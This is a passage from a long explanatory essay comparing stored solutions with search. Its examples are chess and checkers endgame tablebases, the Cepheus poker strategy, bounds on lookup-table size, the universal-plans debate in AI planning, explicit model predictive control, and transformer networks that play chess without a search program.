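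Recording one of three equally likely outcomes would take about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). The Syzygy files use less than that per position, even though they also store distances. The data compress well because outcomes are often easy to predict, especially when one side has far more pieces. Some of the stored play is far beyond what anyone could calculate at the board. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, about 517 moves by each side, before White makes a winning capture.

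There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions, roughly 90 times as many as seven-piece positions. In February 2026 Lichess released tables that Marc Bourzutschky had generated for some of them. The tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless one side makes a capture first. A move without a capture therefore leads to another position in the set, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so Bourzutschky could solve these positions without first solving the other eight-piece endings.

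This set has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions, only 1.3% of the eight-piece total, yet it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice, because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives. A table's coverage of a domain therefore depends heavily on whether one counts every position once or weights it by how often it occurs.

Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon. In May 2026 de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced a program that could in principle generate them on fairly ordinary hardware. He had made two of the 2,520 tables required. The table for four knights against two rooks took under six hours, and its statistics matched Bourzutschky's independent calculations. He guesses that the largest tables would take from about two weeks to a month each, and that the complete set would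 fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He does not expect the set to be finished before the end of 2030, and thinks the real problem is finding someone to host the data.

### Positions and rules that the tables leave out

A seven-piece table has no entry for a position with eight pieces, so a program that relies on the table has to search until a capture leaves seven. The chess engine Stockfish looks up the stored outcomes during its search to choose which endings to aim for, and uses the stored distances to finish the game once it reaches one.

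Stockfish gains little from endgame tables. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Jouni Uski reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version with tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference of 1.3 Elo points with a margin of error of 1.5. A strong search program evidently gets most of the tables' practical benefit without them, although this test doesn't show that it plays every ending perfectly.

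Castling also causes a problem, because a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved, and the arrangement of the pieces doesn't reveal this. Tablebases generally assume that castling is impossible, which is almost always right so late in the game. According to Lichess, less than 0.2% of all eight-piece positions have castling rights. But Erik Pogosyants composed a chess problem in which the intended solution is for White to castle on the second move, giving checkmate. A tablebase omits that solution and gives a different first move, which wins in 33 moves.

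Some tables also ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions an eight-piece position that is a win in 584 moves, but only if the players ignore this rule. The Syzygy tables avoid the problem by measuring the distance to the next winning capture, winning pawn move or mate, since a capture or pawn move restarts the count. As a result, their moves do not always lead to the quickest mate.

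In 1988 the international chess federation extended the fifty-move rule to 75 moves in six kinds of ending, because tables had revealed wins that took more than fifty, but in 1992 it restored the fifty-move limit for all of them. In correspondence chess, players may now claim a win based on a seven-piece table, regardless of the rule. The same position can therefore be a win in one competition and a draw in another, and a table that stores one outcome per position can be correct for only one of them.

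A bigger rule change would make far more entries wrong. If stalemate counted as a win for the side that caused it, many endings with king and pawn against king would turn from draws into wins. Updating a search program would take only a few edited lines, but updating a tablebase would mean repeating the whole backward construction. The failure would also be harder to notice than when a position has too many pieces, in which case the program finds no entry and can switch to another method. After a rule change, it would still find an entry and play the old move.

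### A stored strategy for poker

Working backwards is straightforward in chess because both players see the whole board, so a position has the same value however they reached it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold. That depends on how the opponent would have played each hand up to then, so no one can solve the end of the game without considering the beginning.

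Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), calculated a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. They treated situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards as a single decision point, because the player to act cannot tell them apart. There are 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. For each of these, the strategy gives probabilities of folding, calling and raising. It has to mix its actions because an opponent could exploit a player who always or never bluffed with a certain hand.

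The algorithm, CFR+, improves the strategy by playing it against itself. At every decision point it keeps a running total for each action, called a regret, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy did. In the next round it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets. If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −4, it raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter of the time and never folds. CFR+ also resets negative totals to zero. If folding then turns out to be better by 2, its total becomes 2 and the strategy sometimes folds in the next round. Under the older version of the algorithm, the total would only rise from −4 to −2 and the strategy would still never fold.

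Repeated play of this kind approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. With the older algorithm, the average of the strategies over all rounds is guaranteed to approach this equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues found that the latest strategy was harder to exploit than the average, so they used the latest one.

The calculation ran for 1,579 rounds on a cluster of 200 computers and took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years of work for a single processor core. Without compression it would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, but the final files occupy 10.9 terabytes.

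Bowling and colleagues calculated that the best possible opponent could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game against the strategy. They compared this with the luck of the cards over a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 games an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years will play about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total over all those games has a standard deviation of about 5 × √61,000,000, or 39,000 big blinds. The best possible opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but would still have more than a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. For this reason, the researchers call the game "essentially" solved.

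The strategy, called Cepheus, does not adapt to its opponent. Its probabilities depend only on the cards and bets of the current game, so it does not bluff more against an opponent who folds too often. Bluffing more would win more from that opponent, but it would expose the strategy to losses against someone who stopped folding. An equilibrium strategy gives up the extra winnings in exchange for its guarantee.

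An extended version, which Bowling and colleagues published in 2017 under the same title, shows how much less Cepheus wins than a perfect counter-strategy would. A perfect counter-strategy would win 440.8 thousandths of a big blind per game from Hyperborean 2009, an earlier poker program, but Cepheus won only 18.9. The 2008 version was much less exploitable, at 266.8, but lost slightly more to Cepheus, at 22.5. A strategy's results against one strong opponent are therefore a poor guide to how much it could lose to another.

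Cepheus profits from its opponents' mistakes even though it doesn't look for them. Bowling and colleagues put it online and ranked the people who had played at least 500 games, using only half of each person's games for the ranking. In the other half, the top-ranked fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per game, more than the 50 thousandths that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker opponent. A chess tablebase is similarly limited because it stores the same outcome for every drawing move, including those that would give a human opponent the most chances to go wrong.

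### Checkers, a solution that still searches

Schaeffer spent 18 years on a solution to checkers that uses both a table and search. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in full, so they worked backwards to build a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until every line needed for the proof reached the table. Checkers suits this method because players must capture when they can, which soon clears the board.

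They saved only the first part of the forward search, about 10 million positions, because saving every line would have needed many tens of terabytes. When a game goes past the end of a saved line, the program searches again for roughly two minutes at a time until it reaches the table. This is close to what Amos calls a semi-amortized method.

The solution guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, but not a win against one who blunders. A proof that the game is a draw does not need to include the best reply to every mistake, so the saved lines may not contain it.

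### The smallest table that stores its inputs

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculates how many questions a program of a given size must answer correctly before we can be sure it is not a lookup table. The argument concerns a table that stores some representation of each input and its output, and a program that searches the table for the input and returns the matching output.

Let N be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that N/2 pairs make N entries. Some entries may be the same, for example if several inputs have the same output. Suppose that the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times, and that the table represents it by a codeword of lᵢ bits. The length of the whole table is then

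L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ

The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where each one ends. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit:

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

One can think of 1 as a budget from which a codeword of length l takes 2^(−l). A 1-bit codeword uses up half of it, and a 10-bit codeword less than a thousandth. The shortest table spends the whole budget, and spends it in proportion to how often each entry occurs, because otherwise one could save bits by shortening a common codeword and lengthening a rare one. Therefore 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/N, which gives

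lᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ)

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) = N × H

Here H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to identify an entry picked at random from the table. If all the entries are different, every nᵢ is 1 and the minimum is N log₂ N.

For example, four input-output pairs make eight entries. If all eight differ, each needs 3 bits, so the table needs at least 24 bits. If the four inputs share one output, each input still needs 3 bits but each output entry needs only 1, for a total of 16 bits. A tester can therefore rule out a table faster by choosing inputs with many different outputs.

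Harwood applies this to a black box that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Suppose the program inside has 8 × 10⁹ bits, or one gigabyte, and the tester chooses strings so that no input or output ever repeats. With k pairs there are 2k entries, so a table is impossible once

2k log₂(2k) > 8 × 10⁹

This happens at about k = 1.4 × 10⁸, when there are about 285 million entries of about 28 bits each. A one-gigabyte program that has answered 143 million such questions correctly cannot have stored all the questions and answers. But it might compute a different function that gives the same results on those strings, so the test doesn't prove that it will add the zeros correctly next time.

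The bound doesn't apply to tables that store no inputs, such as chess tablebases. A program calculates a number from the position of the pieces and uses it as the address of the entry. Lichess's server does this for every lookup. Storing the inputs for the seven-piece tables would take about 50 bits for each of about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ entries. The inputs alone would take up 2.6 petabytes, about 140 times the size of the actual files.

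The same is true of the 75-megabyte table for the walled five-by-five grid. Harwood's minimum for that table is over 700 megabytes when its inputs are included, but an agent with a 100-megabyte program could still be using the complete table.

Readers commenting on Harwood's essay asked about programs that apply a function to the input, such as taking a remainder, before looking anything up. Harwood replied that such programs are partly tables and partly computation, and agreed that ruling out any use of a table would require counting distinct outputs instead. That test is much weaker for chess, where an entry might have only three possible values.

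Once the inputs are gone, the size depends on how predictable the outputs are:

| Stored solution | Entries | Size | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, up to ten pieces | 3.9 × 10¹³ positions | 237 GB | 0.05 |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions | 18.4 TB | 0.35 |
| Chess, part of eight pieces | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions | 63 TiB | 1.1 |
| Two-player limit hold'em | 1.4 × 10¹³ decision points | 10.9 TB | 6.3 |

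The checkers table stores only wins, losses and draws, while the eight-piece chess table also stores distances and the poker files have to provide probabilities. Solved games can be compressed much further than any of these. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) reports storing up to 12 million solved positions per byte for Breakthrough, a game played only with pawns, compared with 154 for checkers.

One commenter argued that computing a function is a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood answered that one can point to the row for a particular input in a table, even a compressed one, but not in a program that computes the answer directly. This distinction is clear for the 24 entries of the open grid but less clear for the checkers files, where 154 positions share a byte and a program has to decompress a block of data to recover any one of them.

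## Reaction plans and precomputed controllers

A chess tablebase can cover every reply because the rules limit what an opponent can do. No such rules limit what can happen around a robot, and someone may move the object it was about to pick up. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued over whether a designer could still work out a robot's response to every situation in advance. Control engineers later did so for a narrower class of problems, in which the stored response is provably the one an optimizer would compute.

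### Universal plans

A classical planner takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. If something unexpected happens halfway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the planner a goal but no starting state. The planner then can't rely on a single sequence of events, so it has to specify a reaction for each anticipated situation. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. The robot repeatedly checks its situation and carries out the matching reaction.

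In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them down or moves them. A fixed sequence of moves fails once the baby interferes, but a universal plan has a reaction for the new arrangement, just as the grid table has an entry for the cell an agent lands on after a push. Until then, people had programmed such reactive behaviour by hand, but Schoppers's planner generated it from a description of what each action does.

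The method in the thesis *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) allows search. Even before any planning, the robot can usually find something to do by searching, though its choice may be "both too late and seriously wrong". The planner then adds rules that spare the robot some of this searching.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that the table would usually be far too big. Two replies and Ginsberg's answer to them appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine* (vol. 10, no. 4).

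Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, which the agent can carry out immediately. This excludes entries such as "think about what to do next". A universal plan is a policy, and Ginsberg asks how large an explicit description of it has to be.

Suppose the agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. With a actuators that are each on or off, there are 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation, so the number of universal plans is

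(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Ginsberg compares this with the number of electronic circuits that could represent a plan. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two signals into one, and there are 16 types of gate. Specifying a circuit with g gates means choosing a type for each gate and a source for each of the 2g + a inputs, two for every gate and one for every actuator. Each source is one of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

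16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. Since a circuit represents only one plan, a shortage of circuits means that some plans need more gates.

With 20 sensors and one actuator, for example, there are 2^1,048,576 plans but fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits of 30,000 gates, so nearly all the plans need more than 30,000 gates. With 30 sensors, nearly all need more than 20 million. Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates needed grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Accepting slightly inaccurate movements would not help, because even a circuit with one output, which only decides whether to act, is usually this large.

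Ginsberg's argument is about typical functions, and he acknowledges that a particular plan could be much smaller. If a sensor reported "you should take action 1 now", the plan would be trivial, but the planning would have to happen inside the sensor. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! (362,880) situations. Ginsberg objects that Nilsson added sensors designed for this problem, including one that reported how much of the word was already complete.

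Ginsberg also doubts that realistic tasks are simple enough for universal plans. A person placing two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first may carry both at once, place the second one first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the right move completely. A person planning to attack the queen can wait to decide what to do if the opponent lets the queen be captured, but a universal plan needs a response to every reply in advance.

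An agent could use an approximate plan and accept that it will sometimes act pointlessly. Ginsberg thinks this is reasonable for walking or playing a video game, but not for tasks where thinking longer should help the agent do better. Alternatively, some entries could call a planner, but then the table is only a store of plans made earlier. Ginsberg says an agent in an uncertain world has to observe and think before it acts.

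Ginsberg's conclusion is narrower than this slogan, because he objects only to covering every situation. He does not deny that a designer could prepare for every fairly probable situation, and even for the "vaguely likely ones". But a designer who prepares only for these must either let the agent replan or accept that its abilities will stay limited.

### Chapman's block-stacking program

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, so it would also rule out vision, because the computation would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and a program can treat large groups of the others alike.

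Ginsberg had anticipated part of this objection, since a planning program also runs on a collection of gates. He thought programs could plan because people can and because the environment behaves predictably. Chapman answers that the same predictability can keep a reactive system small.

Chapman was defending Pengi, a program that plays a video game. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) describes the program's behaviour as complex and apparently planful, though the program has no explicit model of the world. Its visual system places markers on parts of the image, and these serve as memory. Pengi can therefore respond differently to identical sensor readings, whereas Ginsberg's definition allows only one response to each reading.

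To show that such a system could handle the fruitcake problem, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead (no relation to Block's conversation machine, which has the same nickname). It copies a stack of lettered blocks, using a control circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that can move markers, find a block with a given letter, and report what is under a marker. The program works like this:

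1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and back up one block, then jumps right until there are no more blocks. The marker is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks it.
3. It moves another marker up from that block to the top of whatever stack the block is in. If other blocks are in the way, it puts the top one on the table and checks again.
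4. It places the block on the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. If that marker is over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, it returns to the second step.

Chapman's example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ (45!) ways. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them without comparing possible moves or predicting their results. It needs so few gates because it ignores almost everything in the scene. For instance, if a block is buried, Blockhead moves all the blocks on top of it to the table, regardless of which blocks they are.

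The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in practice reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation's data, so Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors partly applies here. Chapman argues that most of the visual operations are general ones that human vision probably also has, and that nobody designed them for stacking blocks. This seems a fair answer, but the gate count is still a poor guide to the size of a complete robot.

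Chapman also acknowledges that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and cannot cope with some new situations. He still dismisses attempts to combine a reactive system with a classical planner, saying that such hybrids have the worst features of both. Combining stored responses with search has worked very well for board games at least, including in AlphaGo and the solution to checkers.

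### Caches and variables

Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), was more conciliatory. It describes universal plans as a cache, a store of results kept for reuse, with one reaction for each class of situations. Using more memory reduces the average time to choose an action. Schoppers rejects both computing everything on the spot and storing everything, but argues for storing more.

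*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg takes this distinction to be common ground.

Five years later, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reexamined this count. Ginsberg had assumed that the sensors were independent, so that all 2ⁿ combinations of readings could occur. If only w combinations can occur, the size of the average plan grows in proportion to w/log w. The average plan is still enormous for a world of N blocks, where w is roughly Nᴺ, but Schoppers's actual plans for that world grew only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 increases the number of states from about 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁶, while a plan that grows as N³ becomes only eight times as large.

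Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule like "to clear block x, move whatever is on top of it to the table" applies to every block, but a table without variables needs separate entries for each one. McDermott's program for remembering the judge's name saves space in the same way.

Ginsberg showed that almost all possible plans are too large to store, and his critics showed that some useful plans are small enough to store. Neither result is enough to determine whether a given task has a small plan.

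### Small plans, fast plans and complete plans

Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), judged that the dispute had not settled the question formally. They required a universal plan to reach the goal from every state where this is possible, and asked whether such a plan could also be small and fast, meaning that its memory and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

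Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. If the plan can be large, a designer can store the first action of a shortest route to the goal from every state and arrange the entries as a tree of yes-or-no questions, so that finding an entry takes one question for each fact about the state. If the plan can be slow, a short program can compute a shortest route at every step and take its first action. The two grid agents described earlier use these methods, and the second method shows that a universal plan in this formal sense can perform internal search.

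No universal plan can be both small and fast for all planning problems unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, collapses. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not. The proof turns a standard hard problem into a planning problem. The hard problem is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C" can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

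A formula with n variables can contain at most 8n³ different clauses. In the planning problem, the goal is to tick off every possible clause, and clauses that are not in the formula start out ticked. One kind of action sets a variable to true or false, and another ticks off a clause that the chosen values make true. The agent can reach the goal only if the formula has a solution, and it needs at most 8n³ + 2n actions. A single universal plan would work for every formula with n variables, because the formula affects only the starting state. If the plan were small and fast, running it would quickly solve the hard problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution.

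The theorem limits amortization because, for some families of problems, no amount of advance work can produce a small, fast policy that always succeeds. It would apply even to a plan that no computer could have calculated.

The theorem does not rule out good policies for particular problems. If a program can find shortest plans quickly, a small and fast universal plan exists, because the agent can run that program. The theorem is also consistent with Blockhead, which stacks blocks correctly but does not try to use the fewest moves. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Bart Selman showed in 1994, under a similar assumption, that for some goals in the blocks world, no small and fast universal plan always produces a shortest solution.

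Following shortest routes also keeps an agent that replans after every action from looping. Suppose there are two switches, p and q, and the goal is to turn p on. When q is on, a planner returns the plan "turn q off, then turn p on". When q is off, it returns "turn q on, then turn p on". Both plans work, but an agent that carries out only the first action and then plans again will flip q forever. A fixed rule can also lead to a loop. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) describes an agent without memory that looks for a missing person by always walking to the farthest point it can see. In one arrangement of obstacles on a three-by-three grid, it walks back and forth between two corners and never finds the person.

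### Explicit model predictive control

Model predictive control is a method for controlling systems such as vehicles and chemical plants. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the effects of possible command sequences and chooses the one that best meets its objective. It carries out the first command, then repeats the calculation from the new state. Explicit model predictive control does the optimization beforehand for all states and stores the result.

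A very small example has one number x as its state, which we can think of as the distance from a target. The command u changes it to

x' = x + bu

where b describes the effect of the actuator, the part that carries out the command. Let b = 1, and suppose that u must lie between −1 and 1. The controller looks one step ahead and minimizes x'² + u², so it tries to end up near zero without using a large command.

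Substituting for x' gives (x + u)² + u². The slope of this expression with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero when u = −x/2. If x is more than 2 away from zero, that command breaks the limit, and the best one allowed is the nearest limit. The complete solution is therefore

u = −x/2 if x is between −2 and 2

u = −1 if x is greater than 2

u = 1 if x is less than −2

A controller that stores these three lines gives the same command as one that solves the minimization at every step. Starting from 3, both move the state to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The stored version is an amortized policy but not quite a lookup table, because it has to calculate −x/2. Its three rules cover infinitely many states, and unlike a typical trained network, it is exact in all of them.

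In 2002, Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari and colleagues showed in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems* that when a control problem has a linear model, a quadratic objective, and linear limits on states and commands, the states divide into regions with flat boundaries. In each region, the best command is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

The rule in each region is linear because the region corresponds to one set of active limits, meaning the limits that the best sequence of commands reaches. Once these limits are known, the remaining problem is to minimize a quadratic function subject to linear equations, and its solution is linear in the state. While operating, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its rule.

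The difficulty is the number of regions. With q separate limits, there are up to 2^q sets of active limits. In the example, each command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so looking N steps ahead gives at most 3^N combinations, or 59,049 for ten steps.

Many combinations are never optimal. If the controller in the example minimizes the total cost over two steps, only five of the nine combinations occur. The boundaries are at 5/3 and 3 on either side of zero, and the first command in the middle region is −3x/5. With three steps, seven of 27 combinations occur. The count stays low because the state is a single number. With several state variables and commands, the count often rises quickly with the number of steps, and the controller has to store the boundaries and the rule for each region.

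Engineers therefore use the explicit method mainly for small systems that need commands very quickly or have cheap processors. Applications include electrical power converters and traction control in cars. The method also lets engineers examine the complete rule before using it. For larger systems, they usually solve the optimization while the controller is running.

### A reversed actuator

Now suppose that someone connects the actuator the wrong way round, so that b = −1. The stored rule still gives u = −x/2, but the command now pushes the state away from zero:

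x' = x − u = x + x/2 = 1.5x

The state moves from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. After that, the command stays at its limit and the state moves away by 1 at every step.

A controller that optimizes at every step does the same if its model still has b = 1. At x = 1, it predicts that u = −0.5 will bring the state to 0.5, and it chooses that command because the predicted result has the lowest cost. The state instead goes to 1.5, and the controller optimizes again from there with the same wrong model.

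With the correct value, b = −1, the controller minimizes (x − u)² + u² instead. The best command is then u = x/2, which halves the state at each step. The controller could also estimate b from a single wrong move. If a command of −0.5 changes the state from 1 to 1.5 and there is no other disturbance, then b = (1.5 − 1)/(−0.5) = −1.

| Controller, with the actuator reversed | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
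|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Optimizer using b = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Optimizer given b = −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Optimizer that estimates b after its first move | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

Search has an advantage in this example only if its model has been corrected, because an optimizer with an outdated model produces the same bad commands as an outdated table.

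Even the corrected model helps only because the stored rule does not take b as an input. A designer who expected b to change could have solved the problem for every b as well as every x. The stored rule would then be u = −bx/(1 + b²), cut off at the limits, and with b = −1 it would recover just as quickly. But each additional quantity that might change adds cases the stored solution must cover, which is Ginsberg's problem again, while a program that optimizes at every step needs only the new value.

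Many errors in the model do little harm. Near zero, the original stored rule gives x' = (1 − b/2)x, so the state shrinks whenever b is between 0 and 4. If wear halves the actuator's strength to b = 0.5, each step still removes a quarter of the distance. If b is 3, the state overshoots zero but ends up half as far away. At b = 4 it keeps jumping between 1 and −1, and if b is negative it moves away from zero. The rule can tolerate a wrong value of b because it responds to the actual state at every step, which lets it correct the results of earlier commands as long as they push in the right direction and not too hard.

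Universal plans can also handle unexpected changes in the world, but not changes in what actions do. When the baby moves a block, the plan has a reaction for the new arrangement. But the planner derives those reactions from a description of each action's effects. If the robot's gripper were rewired so that the command to close opened it, the plan would keep prescribing "close" while the block stayed on the table.

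## Neural networks that play chess without a search program

Engineers can precompute exact responses for a small controller, but nobody can do this for every chess position. A neural network can instead learn to approximate the judgements of a chess engine that searches, and then play without the engine.

The strongest chess engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero), use a neural network to evaluate positions and a search program to examine many continuations. Researchers call a player "searchless" if it uses a network without a search program. Some of these players still compare moves one step ahead, and their networks may also look ahead internally.

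### Learning from 15 billion evaluated moves

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 as a teacher. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to compute.

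Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of c centipawns into a winning percentage:

winning percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An equal position gives 50%, an extra pawn 59% and three extra pawns 75%. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network to predict which bin Stockfish's estimate for a given move falls into.

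The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and its input is a position written out as text, followed by one move. To play, the program works like this:

1. It lists the legal moves, usually about 30.
2. It runs the network once for each move. Each run gives a probability for every bin.
3. It averages the percentages of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. If the network gives equal probability to a bin at 60% and a bin at 70%, the move's value is 65%.
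4. It plays the move with the highest value.

This is amortization from examples solved by Stockfish. Evaluating a move takes the same amount of computation, however complicated the position is.

### Results with and without search

In blitz, a fast form of chess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Solving one usually requires finding every move of a sequence.

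Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Both engines have a policy network, which gives a probability for each move, and a value network, which estimates the game's result from a position. Their search program uses both networks. In each simulation, it follows one line of play from the current position and updates its estimates for the moves along that line.

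| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

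Searching with 400 simulations raises AlphaZero's Elo rating by 478 points over its value network alone, and Leela's by 440. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 440 points higher is expected to score about 93%. Stockfish, given the same time per move as when it produced the training data, is rated 412 points above the network trained on that data. Their puzzle scores are closer, with the network failing 4.6% and Stockfish 0.2%, but one missed tactic can lose a game.

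Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between engines, because the engines differ in training and the information they receive. Comparing each engine with its own networks is more informative about search.

### Evidence that the network is not a table

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appear in the training data. Even if the network solved all 133 of those from memory, it must have solved 9,407 (over 95%) of the other 9,867 positions, which a lookup table of the training data would not contain.

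The network's size is also evidence against its being a lookup table. Recording one of 128 bins takes 7 bits, so the 15.3 billion labels take about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits each, the 270 million parameters can hold about 8.6 billion bits, roughly a twelfth as much.

This comparison is rough because the labels can be compressed. Many moves in the same position have similar values, and the seven-piece endgame tables need only 0.35 bits per position. At that rate, all the labels would take 5.4 × 10⁹ bits and would fit into the network. (Harwood's minimum size for a table doesn't help, since it assumes that the table stores its inputs.)

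The smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on the full data is too small to store all its training labels. Its 9 million parameters hold about 2.9 × 10⁸ bits, and even at 0.35 bits each, the labels would need almost 19 times that much space. The network still solved 88.9% of the puzzles, so it must have learned regularities that hold across positions, though this doesn't show whether they resemble a search or a large set of rules of thumb.

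### Help from the surrounding program

The network has trouble finishing games that it has almost won. The researchers labelled every forced mate as 100%, whether it took two moves or twenty, and by their formula a lead of more than about 13 pawns falls into the same top bin. The network therefore can't reliably distinguish a quick win from a slow one. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. The network also receives no record of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually make a mistake. Endgame tables avoid this by storing distances as well as outcomes.

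Ruoss and colleagues solved the problem by calling Stockfish. When the network valued all of its top five moves above 99%, their program checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. The Lichess ratings therefore measure the network together with a search engine that helped it finish games. Stockfish helped only after the network had reached an overwhelming position, so it can't explain how the network got there, but it may have turned some draws into wins.

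The program also had to check for repetition, because a game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times and the network receives only the current position. Before choosing a move, the program checked whether any move would complete a repetition and, if so, set that move's value to 50%.

More basically, comparing all the legal moves is itself an internal search one move deep, as it is with a tablebase. Ruoss and colleagues also trained two other types of network. One evaluates only positions, so the program has to work out the position after each legal move and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The other, trained by behavioural cloning (imitation of a teacher's choices), predicts Stockfish's preferred move in a single run, without comparing moves.

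Among networks with 9 million parameters, the one that evaluates moves solved 83.3% of the puzzles, the one that evaluates positions solved 77.5%, and the one that imitates choices solved 65.7%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, since each position provides about 30 move values but only one preferred move. Comparing moves one step ahead is evidently not essential at this level, because Leela's policy network does not do this and its tournament rating was only 7 points below the largest network's.

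### The grandmaster claim

Ruoss and colleagues described a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of how to train such networks further, uses "master" instead because the researchers think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. They point to the gap between the ratings of 2895 against people and 2299 against engines. Critics had raised similar doubts online when Ruoss and colleagues' work first appeared, adding that Lichess ratings are usually higher than the international federation ratings used to award the title. Team members replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of its 365 games up to then, which persuaded at least one critic.

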